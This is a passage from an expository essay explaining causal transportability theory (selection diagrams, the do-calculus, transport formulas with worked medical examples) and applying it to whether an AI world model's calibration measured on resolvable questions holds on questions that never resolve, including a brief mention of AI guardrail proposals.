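# Transportability Theory and the Transfer of Calibration from Resolvable to Unresolvable Questions

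## What is calibration, and why might it fail on questions nobody can check?

Transportability theory is the branch of causal inference that states when a finding from one population justifies a conclusion about another. For example, doctors may want to apply a drug trial's result from one city to another city where the residents are older. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, developed the theory for causal effects that researchers learn by experiment in one population and want to apply in a second, where they can only observe. The same problem arises for other kinds of findings, including calibration, which is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster reports and how often the forecasts come true.

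Suppose a world model is an AI system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world. Its operators collect every statement it gave a probability of 80%, wait for the answers, and find that 80% of the statements were true. They then give it a statement whose truth nobody will ever establish, and it again returns 80%. Whether they can trust this probability as much as the earlier ones depends on what their earlier check measured.

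### The calibration curve

Write Q for the probability that the model reports for a statement, and Y for the true answer, with Y = 1 if the statement is true and Y = 0 if it is false. The calibration curve gives, for each reported probability q, the share of statements with that report which are true: P(Y=1 | Q=q). A calibrated model is one for which this share equals q at every value it reports. Here is an invented record of 1,000 statements whose answers have come in:

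| Reported probability | Statements | True | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| 50% | 200 | 104 | 52% |
| 80% | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| 95% | 100 | 91 | 91% |

The 50% row is off by two points, which is well within chance variation for 200 statements. The 95% row falls four points short, a little under two standard errors, which suggests but does not establish some overconfidence at high probabilities. Otherwise the record is good, though this is a fairly modest achievement. Since 575 of the 1,000 statements are true, a model that reported 57.5% every time would be perfectly calibrated, but its reports would not help users distinguish true statements from false ones.

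The curve depends on which statements are counted as well as on the model, because P(Y=1 | Q=q) is a frequency over statements. Suppose 300 of the 400 statements in the 80% row concern the economy, and 255 of those are true (85%), while the other 100 concern court rulings, and 65 of those are true (65%). In total, 320 of the 400 are true (80%). If next year's statements are all about court rulings, and the unchanged model does exactly as well on them as before, only 65% of the statements it rates at 80% will be true.

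In the extreme case, someone who knew all the answers could make a new set from only the 80 false statements in that row. The model would still report 80% for each statement, but none of them would be true. Only a forecaster that is certain and right every time stays calibrated on every subset, so anyone who claims that a model is calibrated needs to say on which set.

Real differences between question sets are less extreme than that, but still large. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. In most of these tests, the models reported how confident they were that their chosen answer was correct. Across all the tests, they reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, but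 all but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect.

Those sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built one that holds the subject fixed. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and reports the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the truth. United States life tables supply the actual probability. With a margin of one year, the models reported 34.2% on average, but the actual figure was 9.6%. With a margin of twenty years, they reported 80.5%, and the actual figure was 92.0%. These are averages, and a single steep curve could in principle produce both gaps, but the gaps do rule out a flat correction. Subtracting the overall gap of nine points from every report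 would leave reports on the hard questions far too high and push those on the easy ones further below the truth.

### Resolvable and unresolvable questions

A resolvable question is one whose answer becomes known well enough to score a prediction. "Will the unemployment rate that the statistics office publishes next month be above 4.5%?" is resolvable. Once the office publishes the rate, Y takes the value 0 or 1 and the prediction goes into a row of the table. An unresolvable question has a true answer, but it never becomes known well enough to score a prediction. An example is "Did the emperor Constantine privately believe in the Christian God when he marched on Rome in 312?" Presumably he either did or did not. Chronicles, coins and inscriptions record what he and others said and did, and a model can use them to estimate a probability. But no later publication will settle the question,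 so the prediction never enters the table.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, call outcomes that nobody can check "unverifiable" and give several examples: the causal effect of a policy, political and economic conditions in the distant future, and whether a post counts as misinformation. The usual ways of scoring a forecast all compare it with an observed outcome. The Brier score, for instance, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome Y, so it can't be computed without Y. Srinivasan and colleagues instead pay each forecaster according to how close their forecast is to that of a later, better informed forecaster. This can give forecasters a reason to report honestly, but it measures agreement between forecasts, and a calibration curve requires the actual outcomes.

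Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, sorts such questions by who could have seen the answer and when. Only the patient knows which side effects she felt. A witness saw the crime scene, but the investigator who arrived later did not. Nobody sees the consequences of a decision that was not taken. Forecasts for the far future are a borderline case, since the outcome will be observable, though perhaps to no one now alive. Lehmann contrasts these with a forecast of a product's demand next quarter, which a firm can check when the quarter ends, and remarks that such short-term verification is the exception. If that is right, people can measure calibration on only a small and unusual part of the questions they ask.

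Two kinds of sentence are easy to confuse with unresolvable questions. Some, such as "red is the best colour", have no true answer, so calibration does not apply to them. Others are questions whose answers are hidden from the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 50 questions it calls "unknowable", including one about the colour of a particular street kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. These questions are resolvable in the sense used here, because the researchers had the answers.

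Each question offered four options, and the models tended to report 25% confidence, the figure for a blind guess, even though they picked the right option far more often than that. This is possibly because the wrong options, which a person had to invent, were a little less plausible than the truth. If so, the error in the calibration curve came partly from the way the questions were written. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was slightly underconfident on these questions but severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling words from books.

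This problem matters in practice for one AI safety proposal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a non-agentic system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals in the world. One intended use is as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action would do harm, and allows the action only if that probability is low enough. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. If the guardrail blocks the patch, nobody finds out whether it would have done damage, so the guardrail's refusals produce unresolvable questions. Much of what a supervisor would want to know about the agent is no easier to check. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives the formal design of the predictor,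 lists agents' intentions, thoughts and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe and that one can at best infer with some probability. The predictor's track record would come from questions people can check, although they would consult it most on questions they can't.

### Causal models

When a calibration curve differs between two sets of questions, some part of the process that produces the answers or the reports must differ too. Causal models give us a notation for specifying that difference. Pearl and Bareinboim start from the structural causal model, a set of equations that each describe how one variable depends on its causes and on unmodelled factors. A small example has three variables: the tax on tobacco (Z), the amount a person smokes (X) and lung disease (D).

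z = f_Z(u_Z)

x = f_X(z, u_X)

d = f_D(x, u_D)

The u terms are the unmodelled factors, and the model includes a probability distribution over them. For example, u_X might be a person's taste for nicotine and u_D the quality of the air. A mechanism is an equation together with the distribution of its unmodelled factors. The third mechanism is the process by which smoking and bad air lead to disease. A mechanism is assumed to stay the same unless something intervenes on it directly. Doubling the tax changes how much people smoke, but it doesn't change how smoke affects the lungs.

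The model's causal graph, Z → X → D, has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. Each missing arrow represents an assumption. Leaving out the arrow from Z to D, for example, is an empirical assumption that the tax affects disease only through smoking. Someone who thinks the tax also pays for clinics would have to add that arrow.

An intervention, written with the do-operator, replaces one equation with a constant and keeps the rest. Under do(X=0) the second line becomes x = 0, as if a law had stopped everyone from smoking, and P(D | do(X=0)) is the rate of disease that would follow. This can differ from P(D | X=0), the rate among people who happen not to smoke, when smoking and disease share a common cause, called a confounder. An example is a gene that strengthens the taste for nicotine and also weakens the lungs. Non-smokers would then be healthier than average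 partly because fewer of them carry the gene, so a ban on smoking would reduce disease less than a comparison of smokers with non-smokers suggests.

A collider is the reverse arrangement, a common effect of two variables. Suppose that archives keep a letter if its writer was famous or if its contents were scandalous. Survival is then a collider (fame → survival ← scandal). Even if fame and scandal were unrelated when the letters were written, they are related among the surviving letters, because an obscure person's letter had to be scandalous to be kept. A historian who reads only surviving letters will conclude that obscure people led scandalous lives. Controlling for a collider creates a misleading association, unlike controlling for a confounder, which removes one.

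d-separation turns these observations into a test that one can apply to any graph. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A set S of variables blocks a path if either of two conditions holds:

- the path runs through a variable in S that is not a collider on that path;
- the path runs through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its effects further down the graph is in S.

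If S blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given S in every probability distribution that the graph can generate. In the tobacco model, S = {X} blocks the path Z → X → D, so once we know how much a person smokes, the tax rate tells us nothing more about disease. The path from the tax to the taste for nicotine, Z → X ← U_X, contains a collider at X. With S empty it is blocked, and tax and taste are independent. If we look only at people with lung disease, we condition on an effect of X and the path opens. A patient from a high-tax district probably smoked in spite of the price, which points to a strong taste for nicotine. (An open path allows a dependence but does not guarantee one.)

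The test requires only the graph, so it is useful when the numbers are missing. It is also relevant to the table of 1,000 statements, because an analyst who scores only the questions that resolved has conditioned on resolution, just as the historian conditions on survival.

### A question of external validity

Social scientists use the term external validity for the extent to which a study's conclusions hold outside the study. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that most of the literature on it consists of "threats", explanations of what might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere. There are such threats to transferring calibration from resolvable to unresolvable questions. Unresolvable questions may be harder, and the models in the experiments above were most overconfident on hard questions. They may also concern people's minds and motives more often than published figures, and the evidence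 on them may consist largely of what interested parties chose to say. These are reasons for caution, but we can't tell from a list of threats when the curve would carry over, and someone who relied only on such lists would never apply a finding outside the original study.

Pearl and Bareinboim look instead for "licensing assumptions", formal conditions that, if true, permit the transfer. They argue that these appear in print less often than threats because citing a threat looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites critics to think of ways it could be false. I think this exposure to criticism is a drawback, but it is also why stating an assumption is useful, since nobody can argue with one that stays private.

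Calibration is harder to transfer than the result of the drug trial. Resolvable questions are the source population, where the calibration curve is measured, and unresolvable questions are the target, where people want to use it. Doctors in the second city can at least observe which of their own patients recover. An analyst can read the unresolvable questions and record the probabilities that the model reports, but the outcome Y is missing for every question, so no sample from the target, however large, will show whether the curve has shifted. Applying the curve to the target therefore has to be justified by assumptions about how the two populations differ, which an analyst records in a graph called a selection diagram, and by whatever evidence bears indirectly on those assumptions. What would have to be the same in both populations for a curve measured on the first to hold on the second?

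## How does a selection diagram show whether a finding holds in another population?

Pearl and Bareinboim give another reason why licensing assumptions are rarer than threats. Anyone can describe a threat in plain English, but stating a licensing assumption requires a language that can define a population precisely and express how two populations differ. They therefore describe each population with a structural causal model. Two populations differ when some of their mechanisms differ, and a licensing assumption states that certain mechanisms are the same in both.

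In their notation, X is a treatment and Y is its outcome, whereas in the calibration problem Y stood for the true answer. P(y | do(x)) is the distribution of outcomes in the source population if everyone received treatment x. An asterisk marks the target population, so P*(y | do(x)) is the same distribution there. Researchers want to know P*(y | do(x)) without running an experiment in the target population.

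### How to draw a selection diagram

Take two structural causal models, M for the source and M* for the target, that share one causal graph. Each variable V_i then has the same list of causes in both populations, but the equation f_i that produces it may differ, and so may the distribution of its unmodelled factors U_i. The selection diagram consists of:

- every arrow in the shared graph;
- an extra arrow S_i → V_i wherever there might be a discrepancy between the populations, either f_i ≠ f_i* or P(U_i) ≠ P*(U_i).

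The extra nodes are the S-nodes, and from here on the letter S stands only for them. One setting of an S-node gives the source's mechanism and the other, s*, gives the target's, so P*(y | do(x)) can be written as P(y | do(x), s*). The two populations can therefore be compared in one graph, using d-separation to check whether the setting of S makes any difference to Y.

Because the definition says "might", an analyst who draws an S-node only declines to rule out a difference at that variable. Leaving an S-node out is the substantive claim, because it asserts that the mechanism is the same in both populations. An analyst who puts an S-node at every variable has not assumed that any mechanism is shared, so the source experiments are useless and the effect can be worked out only from the target's own data, if at all. Anyone who wants to transport a finding therefore has to leave some S-nodes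 out and defend each omission.

Pearl and Bareinboim's theory covers populations that differ by nature. They treat separately the differences that arise when researchers draw two samples from one population by different criteria (sampling selection bias). The theory can't represent two populations if the direction of causation in one is reversed in the other, because no single graph would fit both.

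### Three diagrams for Los Angeles and New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain the method with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York. The numbers here are invented. The trial recorded a two-valued variable Z for each patient, and a survey has measured Z in New York:

| | Treated patients who recover (Los Angeles trial) | Share of Los Angeles | Share of New York |
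|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 72% | 50% | 30% |
| Z = 1 | 48% | 50% | 70% |

In Los Angeles, 60% of treated patients recover. What would the figure be in New York?

Suppose first that Z is age, with Z = 1 for older people. Age affects both who seeks treatment and who recovers, so the graph has the arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. The cities differ in their age distributions, so the analyst adds S → Z. There is no S-node at Y, which means that people of the same age are assumed to respond to the treatment in the same way in both cities. The transport formula is then

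P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor in each term comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from the New York survey, so the formula gives 72% × 0.3 + 48% × 0.7 = 55.2%. Demographers have used this kind of reweighting, called standardisation, for about a century, and the selection diagram adds a way to tell when it is valid.

Now suppose that Z is language skill, with Z = 1 for high skill. Skill affects neither treatment nor recovery, but it tends to rise with age, which affects both, and neither study recorded anyone's age. Suppose also that the two cities have the same age distribution and that New Yorkers simply acquire the skill younger. The S-node still points at Z, but the path from it to the outcome is now S → Z ← age → Y. A difference in how people learn a language can't change how they respond to a drug, so the Los Angeles result applies as it stands:

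P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

The answer is 60%, and an analyst who reweighted by skill would wrongly lower it to 55.2%. Some invented ages show why. Half the people in each city are old, and the treatment cures 80% of the young and 40% of the old. In Los Angeles, 80% of the old and 20% of the young have high skill, which produces the figures in the table. In New York, 90% of the old and 50% of the young have high skill. Highly skilled New Yorkers are therefore younger on average than highly skilled Angelenos, and 54% of them would recover, compared with 48% in Los Angeles. The recovery rate at a given skill level differs between the cities even though the overall rate is the same.

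The survey could also find 70% high skill in New York if people acquire the skill at the same ages in both cities but New York is older, with five old people for every young one. In that case, the S-node points to age, and the true recovery rate in New York is 46.7%. Reweighting by skill corrects only part of the error, because New Yorkers are also older than Angelenos within each skill level. The right calculation would reweight by age, which nobody measured.

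| What Z is | How the cities differ | Correct calculation | Recovery in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Age distribution | Reweight by Z | 55.2% |
| Language skill | How people acquire the skill | Leave the result unchanged | 60% |
| Language skill | Age distribution (unmeasured) | None with these data | 46.7% |

The trial and the survey have the same results in all three rows, so a larger sample of the same figures would not help anyone choose between the rows. Pearl and Bareinboim point out more generally that the age graph can generate every distribution of X, Y and Z that the skill graph can, yet the two graphs require different formulas. They conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one. To choose a formula, an analyst has to know which mechanism produced the difference, and the distribution of the measured variables may not contain that information.

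Their remaining example puts Z on the causal path between treatment and outcome. Suppose that X is a drug, Z is whether a patient's cholesterol falls to a low level, and Y is whether the patient avoids heart disease. The drug acts on the heart partly through cholesterol and partly in other ways (X → Z → Y and X → Y), and a hidden factor affects both who takes the drug and who falls ill. Doctors would like to use cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint, a quick measurement that stands in for a slow and expensive one. Once a trial has shown that cholesterol predicts heart disease, however, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower it, and the drug's own effect on cholesterol may change. The target population can thus be the same city a few years later. The analyst draws S → Z, and the formula becomes

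P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

The weights are now the shares of treated people in the target population at each cholesterol level. Suppose that in the original trial, 90% of treated patients with low cholesterol avoided heart disease, as did 70% of the other treated patients. If 30% of people who take the drug in the target population reach low cholesterol, the estimated share who avoid heart disease is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 70% = 76%. An analyst who used the age formula would weight by cholesterol in the whole population, where perhaps only 10% have a low level, and would get 72%.

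This depends on why P*(z | x) differs from P(z | x). If the drug now works differently on cholesterol, the formula is right. If instead the drug works as before, but the people who now choose to take it have cholesterol that is hard to lower, then P(z | do(x)) hasn't changed and the original result holds without reweighting. The two cases can look alike in observational data. A small second trial that measured only cholesterol would distinguish them, and it would be much cheaper than waiting for heart attacks.

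### Direct transport, trivial transport and S-admissibility

Pearl and Bareinboim build the general method from two simple cases. A relation is directly transportable if it has the same value in both populations, as the overall recovery rate does when the cities differ only in how people acquire language skill. A relation is trivially transportable if researchers can compute it from the target's graph and observational data alone. For example, in the diagram X → Y ← S, with no hidden common cause of X and Y, the effect of X on Y in the target is P*(y | x), which researchers can observe there even if the outcome mechanism differs completely between the populations.

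Most useful cases combine the two, which is possible when a set of measured variables Z is S-admissible. This means that X and Z together d-separate the S-nodes from Y once all arrows into X have been deleted. (Those arrows represent people's reasons for taking the treatment, which a randomised trial overrides.) The effect of the treatment at each value of Z is then directly transportable. If the variables in Z are also fixed before treatment, the standardisation formula gives the overall effect.

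In the age diagram, Z is S-admissible because it blocks the path S → Z → Y. In the skill diagram, where the S-node points at skill, the empty set is S-admissible because skill is a collider that already blocks the path S → Z ← age → Y. Controlling for skill would open that path, which is why reweighting by skill made the estimate worse. An S-node that points only at X can always be ignored. If New Yorkers are more willing than Angelenos to take the drug, that difference changes how many people take it but not its effect on them.

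### From diagram to formula

For more complicated diagrams, analysts need rules for rewriting expressions that contain the do-operator. Pearl introduced three such rules, called the do-calculus, in 1995. The rules involve sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, and each rule depends on a d-separation test in an altered graph.

1. An observation can be dropped: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after deletion of the arrows into X.
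2. An action can be exchanged for an observation: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after deletion of the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
3. An action can be dropped: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w), if X and W d-separate Y from Z after deletion of the arrows into X and the arrows into every Z-variable that is not an ancestor of a W-variable. (Ancestors are traced in the graph without the arrows into X.)

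Rule 1 is ordinary conditional independence, applied to a population in which someone has set X. In rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the paths by which Z and Y could be associated without Z causing Y. If these are all blocked, any association between Z and Y is Z's effect, so Y has the same distribution whether we set Z or observe it. Rule 3 covers actions that have no effect on Y.

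Researchers originally used the rules to remove every do-operator from an expression, so that they could estimate it without an experiment. In transport, the aim is to separate the do-operator from S, as Pearl (2012) explains in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*. The central theorem is that P*(y | do(x)) is transportable if the rules can turn P(y | do(x), s) into an expression in which S appears only in terms without a do-operator. Terms without S are the same in both populations, so researchers can estimate them from experiments in the source. They can estimate the terms with S from observations of the target.

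The cholesterol formula takes four steps:

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | x, s)

The second line splits the effect by cholesterol level, which is always allowed. The third uses rule 1 to drop S from the first factor, because Z is S-admissible. The fourth uses rule 2 on the second factor, because the drug and cholesterol have no common cause. The derivation ends there because P(z | x, s) is the observable quantity P*(z | x).

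The same method yields formulas that few people would guess. For one larger diagram, Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P*(z | w) Σ_t P(w | do(x), t) P*(t)

Here investigators need two quantities from the trial and two others from the target population. They don't need to measure two of the variables in the diagram, because those variables do not appear in the formula. They can work this out before they collect any data.

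### What a negative answer means

If an analyst applies the rules and finds no derivation, there may be none, or the analyst may have missed it. Pearl and Bareinboim's own step-by-step test has the same weakness, since it misses some effects that are transportable. In *Transportability of Causal Effects*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) showed that the condition in the central theorem is necessary as well as sufficient, and gave an algorithm that returns a transport formula whenever one exists. The algorithm breaks the effect into factors and tries to transport each one directly or trivially. If it can do neither for some factor, it stops and returns the part of the diagram that prevents transport. That part always contains an s-hedge, which is roughly a group of variables, including the treatment, that are connected by hidden common causes, with an S-node pointing into the group.

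Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives the full proofs that an effect is transportable if and only if the diagram contains no s-hedge for it, and that the three rules are complete, meaning they can derive every transport formula. Their later paper, *Transportability from Multiple Environments with Limited Experiments*, extends the completeness result to several source populations. An S-node can prevent transport even if it doesn't point at the outcome. For example, if diet affected both who takes the drug and whose cholesterol falls, and nobody had recorded diet, the S-node at cholesterol would be enough to prevent transport.

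The proof for the simplest blocked diagram shows what a negative verdict amounts to. The diagram has an arrow X → Y, a hidden common cause U of both, and an S-node at Y. Let U be a gene that half the population carries, and suppose that carriers, and only carriers, choose to take a certain drug. In Los Angeles, people fall ill exactly when drug and gene don't match, so a carrier falls ill without the drug and a non-carrier falls ill with it. Here are two possibilities for New York:

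- the mechanism is reversed, and people fall ill exactly when drug and gene do match;
- everyone falls ill, whatever they take.

Left to themselves, people in both cities match drug to gene, so observers see nobody fall ill in Los Angeles and everybody fall ill in New York, whichever possibility is true. Under either possibility, a trial in Los Angeles finds that half of those assigned the drug fall ill. But if everyone in New York were made to take the drug, half would fall ill under the reversed mechanism and all of them under the other. The two models therefore fit the diagram and all the data the problem allows, but give different answers for New York.

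No statistical technique or larger sample can get around this. But the verdict doesn't show that the finding fails in the target. Under the reversed mechanism, the Los Angeles figure of one half happens to be correct for New York. The verdict also depends on the diagram and the available data, so an analyst who can measure the gene or defend a further assumption may reach a different verdict or, in some cases, at least put bounds on the answer. A positive verdict depends on them too. If the diagram omits a needed S-node, the formula will produce a precise figure that may be wrong.

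### Does the method ask for too much knowledge?

Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram demands more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, but they also call this knowledge "not vastly different" from what any principled study of causes in observational data requires. That seems a little optimistic. An analyst drawing a causal graph decides which variables affect which, but a selection diagram also requires judging whether each mechanism is the same in a population where nobody has run the experiment. The language example shows that data may not settle this. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest that algorithms that infer causal graphs from data could help where knowledge is missing, but an algorithm can't distinguish two diagrams that fit its data equally well.

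They argue that the analysis is still essential for understanding what knowledge the task needs, and how far the conclusions depend on knowledge that nobody has. This is persuasive, because people who don't draw a diagram still make assumptions. A doctor who quotes the Los Angeles figure to patients in New York has assumed direct transport, perhaps without realizing it. But the analyst still lacks the missing knowledge, and could add an S-node wherever a difference is conceivable and find that very little is transportable, or leave out too many and conclude that almost any finding is.

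### Does it require too much to stay the same?

The epidemiologist Huitfeldt and his co-authors object that a selection diagram requires the two populations to share too much. *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects* (Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an effect can be the same in two populations. It is the same "in distribution" if the whole distribution of outcomes matches, both when everyone is treated and when nobody is. It is the same "in measure" if some comparison of outcomes with and without treatment matches, such as the risk ratio (the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it) or the risk difference.

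S-admissibility requires the outcome to have the same distribution in both populations at each value of the measured variables, so the analyst has to account for every cause of the outcome that differs between them, including causes unrelated to the treatment. Clinicians usually need only a measure of the treatment's effect, such as the risk ratio, to be the same. For example, codeine's side effects depend partly on the gene CYP2D6, whose variants are distributed differently in Norway and Japan. If the risk ratio is the same for Norwegians and Japanese with the same variant, a doctor can adjust for the gene and ignore the other differences between the two countries.

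Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of a homeopathy trial that finds no effect on heart disease. Suppose the rate of disease is 10% in both arms of the trial and 15% in the target population, for reasons nobody has measured. The diagram then needs an S-node at the outcome, and unless the target's data alone identify the effect, the analyst can't conclude anything from the trial about homeopathy's effect there. Yet most people would predict a rate of 15% in the target population with or without the remedy.

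The alternative's weakness is that someone has to choose the measure. When baseline risks differ and the treatment has an effect, the risk ratio and the risk difference can't both be stable. Huitfeldt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have published few accounts of mechanisms that would keep a given measure constant. They propose using the probabilities that a person's outcome would stay the same under treatment. Researchers can generally estimate these only if the treatment doesn't cause the outcome in some people and prevent it in others. They conclude that all the approaches have considerable limitations and that the choice depends on which assumptions experts find most plausible in each case.

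Pearl and Bareinboim anticipated part of this. They describe their results as a worst-case analysis, which allows every variable to modify the effect of every other in any way. An analyst who assumes more, for instance that certain causes don't interact or that an effect only ever runs in one direction, can justify transferring findings in more cases. *Generalizing experimental findings* (2022) lists other strategies, including instrumental variables and proxy variables, that sometimes work when no set of variables is suitable for reweighting.

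Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, illustrate this with an example from Huitfeldt. Los Angeles runs a randomised trial of Russian roulette, in which 17.5% of the players die, against 1% of those who don't play. In New York, where nobody plays, 5% of people die over the same period. The task is to predict New York's death rate if everyone there had to play. The obvious diagram has an arrow from playing (X) to death (Y) and an S-node at Y, because something other than the game evidently kills more people in New York. Under this diagram, the Los Angeles result can't be transported to New York.

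Cinelli and Pearl then split the causes of death. A person dies if poor health is fatal (H), or if the person plays and the bullet is in the chamber that is fired (B), so Y = H or (X and B). H and B are independent, and only H has an S-node, since revolvers presumably work the same way in both cities. In Los Angeles, the game raises the death rate by 16.5 percentage points. Since 99% of people there would otherwise survive, it kills 16.5/99 = 1/6 of them, as expected with a six-chamber revolver. In New York it would kill one sixth of the 95% who would otherwise survive, so the death rate would be 5% + 95%/6 = 20.8%.

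The stable measure here is the ratio of survival rates, which is 5/6 in both cities. Assuming a constant risk ratio would have given a predicted death rate of 87.5%, and assuming a constant risk difference would have given 21.5%. Huitfeldt and colleagues also recommend the survival ratio for harmful exposures, so the two sides agree about the answer and disagree mainly about whether a selection diagram helps to reach it. The diagram most people would draw first doesn't help, and the refined one helps only when combined with the equation for Y, which arrows can't express.

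Cinelli and Pearl also tried the method on real trials of vitamin A supplements for young children. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, the supplements reduced deaths slightly. Cinelli and Pearl combined that result with the death rate among untreated children in West Java, 46 per thousand, and predicted 33 deaths per thousand among treated children there. The West Java trial found 32. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the prediction's 95% interval ran from 25 to 44, and assuming a constant risk difference would have given 43, which is also within that interval. They also warn that the model assumes children die mainly of illnesses on which vitamin A can act, such as measles and diarrhoea. Where other causes of death are common, the key independence no longer follows. Both the roulette and the vitamin calculations use the target population's death rate without treatment, and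 an analyst of unresolvable questions has no comparable figure.

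## What exactly is transported when the finding is a calibration curve?

The drug trial, the roulette game and the vitamin supplements all concerned what would happen if someone intervened, but transporting a calibration curve means transporting an ordinary conditional probability, with no do-operator. In the table for the invented record of 1,000 statements, P(Y=1 | Q=0.8) is 80%. Suppose that someone overwrites the model's reports so that every one reads 80%. This changes no answers, so 57.5% of the statements are still true, and P(Y=1 | do(Q=0.8)) is 57.5%. Overwriting the reports with any other number would give the same result. Leaving aside forecasts that influence their own outcomes, the report has no effect on the truth. The curve is informative only because the two are associated, and they are associated because the model has evidence about the answer.

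### Transport of statistical relations

*Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2011) extended the theory to findings of this kind. A statistical relation is any quantity computable from the joint distribution of the variables. Researchers know the whole distribution in the source but measure only some of the variables in the target. The relation is transportable if these data and the causal diagrams together fix its value in the target. The main motive was to spare a team that has measured dozens of variables in Los Angeles from repeating all of that work in New York. In 2014 Pearl and Bareinboim added that pooling data from both populations gives more precise estimates of whatever the populations have in common.

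One of their diagrams is close to the calibration problem. They give it without a story, so here is an invented one. Doctors know how likely a patient with a cough is to have a certain lung disease, and want the same probability for a second city. Age affects how much people smoke, smoking causes the disease, and both age and the disease affect coughing. The cities differ only in how much people of a given age smoke. In the second city, then,

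P*(age, smoking, disease, cough) = P(age) P*(smoking | age) P(disease | smoking) P(cough | disease, age)

Only one factor on the right has an asterisk, so we can compute the probability of disease given a cough in the second city from a survey of age and smoking there, without diagnosing any patients.

As with causal effects, the analyst needs a selection diagram to show which mechanism changed. But a calibration curve has no do-operator to remove, so the analyst works from the conditional independencies in the diagram instead of using the do-calculus.

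Correa and Bareinboim (2019), in *From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions*, completed this part of the theory with an algorithm that finds a formula for P*(y | x) whenever one exists. In their main example, an internet company has recorded which type of advertisement each customer saw (X), the customer's age (W) and whether the customer bought the product (Y). Age affects both the choice of advertisement and the purchase. The company wants to predict purchases from advertisements in a new country, and what it needs depends on how the countries differ:

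- if only the age distribution differs, it needs census figures from the new country;
- if only the rule for choosing advertisements differs, it needs the new rule;
- if buying behaviour differs, it has to estimate P*(y | x) from scratch in the new country.

The second case has no counterpart in the transport of causal effects, where an S-node that points only at X can always be ignored. Suppose that half the customers in each country are young, and that 10% of young people and 4% of old people who see a video advertisement buy the product. At home, the company shows the video to 80% of young customers and 20% of old ones, and 8.8% of viewers buy. Abroad, it shows the video to 20% of young customers and 80% of old ones, and 5.2% of viewers buy. If the company showed the video to everyone, 7% would buy in either country. The effect of the video is the same in both countries, but the conditional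 probability of buying given that someone saw it is different, because viewers are mostly young at home and mostly old abroad.

In the calibration problem, Q takes the place of X, so a difference in how the reports are produced can shift the curve. This shift may be harder to correct than the one in the advertising example, where recording age is enough because only age affects both X and Y. A world model's report depends on far more than an analyst is likely to record.

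### The transport formula

For every question, the analyst has the report Q and some covariates Z, which are recorded features of the question such as its subject, but the answer Y is available only for resolvable questions. This rules out trivial transport, the usual fallback. A company that doubts its diagram can pay to collect purchase data in the new country, but nobody can collect the answers to unresolvable questions. If the share of true statements with the same report and covariates can differ freely between the populations, the data are compatible with every statement in the target being true and also with every one being false.

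Suppose instead that Y is independent of S given Q and Z. In other words, among questions of the same kind with the same report, the share of true statements is the same in both populations. (This is the S-admissibility condition, except that the arrows into Q stay in the graph, because nobody is randomising the reports.) Then

P*(Y=1 | q) = P(Y=1 | q, s*)

= Σ_z P(Y=1 | q, z, s*) P(z | q, s*)

= Σ_z P(Y=1 | q, z) P(z | q, s*)

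= Σ_z P(Y=1 | q, z) P*(z | q)

As in the cholesterol derivation, the third line drops s* from the first factor, which the independence assumption justifies here. The formula also requires overlap, because the first factor is undefined for any combination of report and covariates that never occurs in the source.

The first factor comes from scored predictions. Analysts can estimate the second, P*(z | q), without any answers by putting a sample of unresolvable questions to the model, recording its reports, and counting how many of the questions with report q have each value of z. The sample has to represent the questions that people will ask. A reader must also be able to determine z by the same rule in both populations without knowing the answer, which rules out a variable such as "whether experts turned out to be wrong".

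As an invented example, let Z record whether a question comes from a domain with direct feedback, where people who make claims regularly find out whether they were right. Weather is such a domain, and private motives mostly are not. This is different from whether the question itself resolves. Nobody will ever know whether it rained last night on a hillside with no gauge and no witness, but weather forecasters get plenty of feedback on similar questions. Conversely, a question about a minister's motives may resolve when an archive releases a diary. Suppose that the statements the model rates at 80% look like this:

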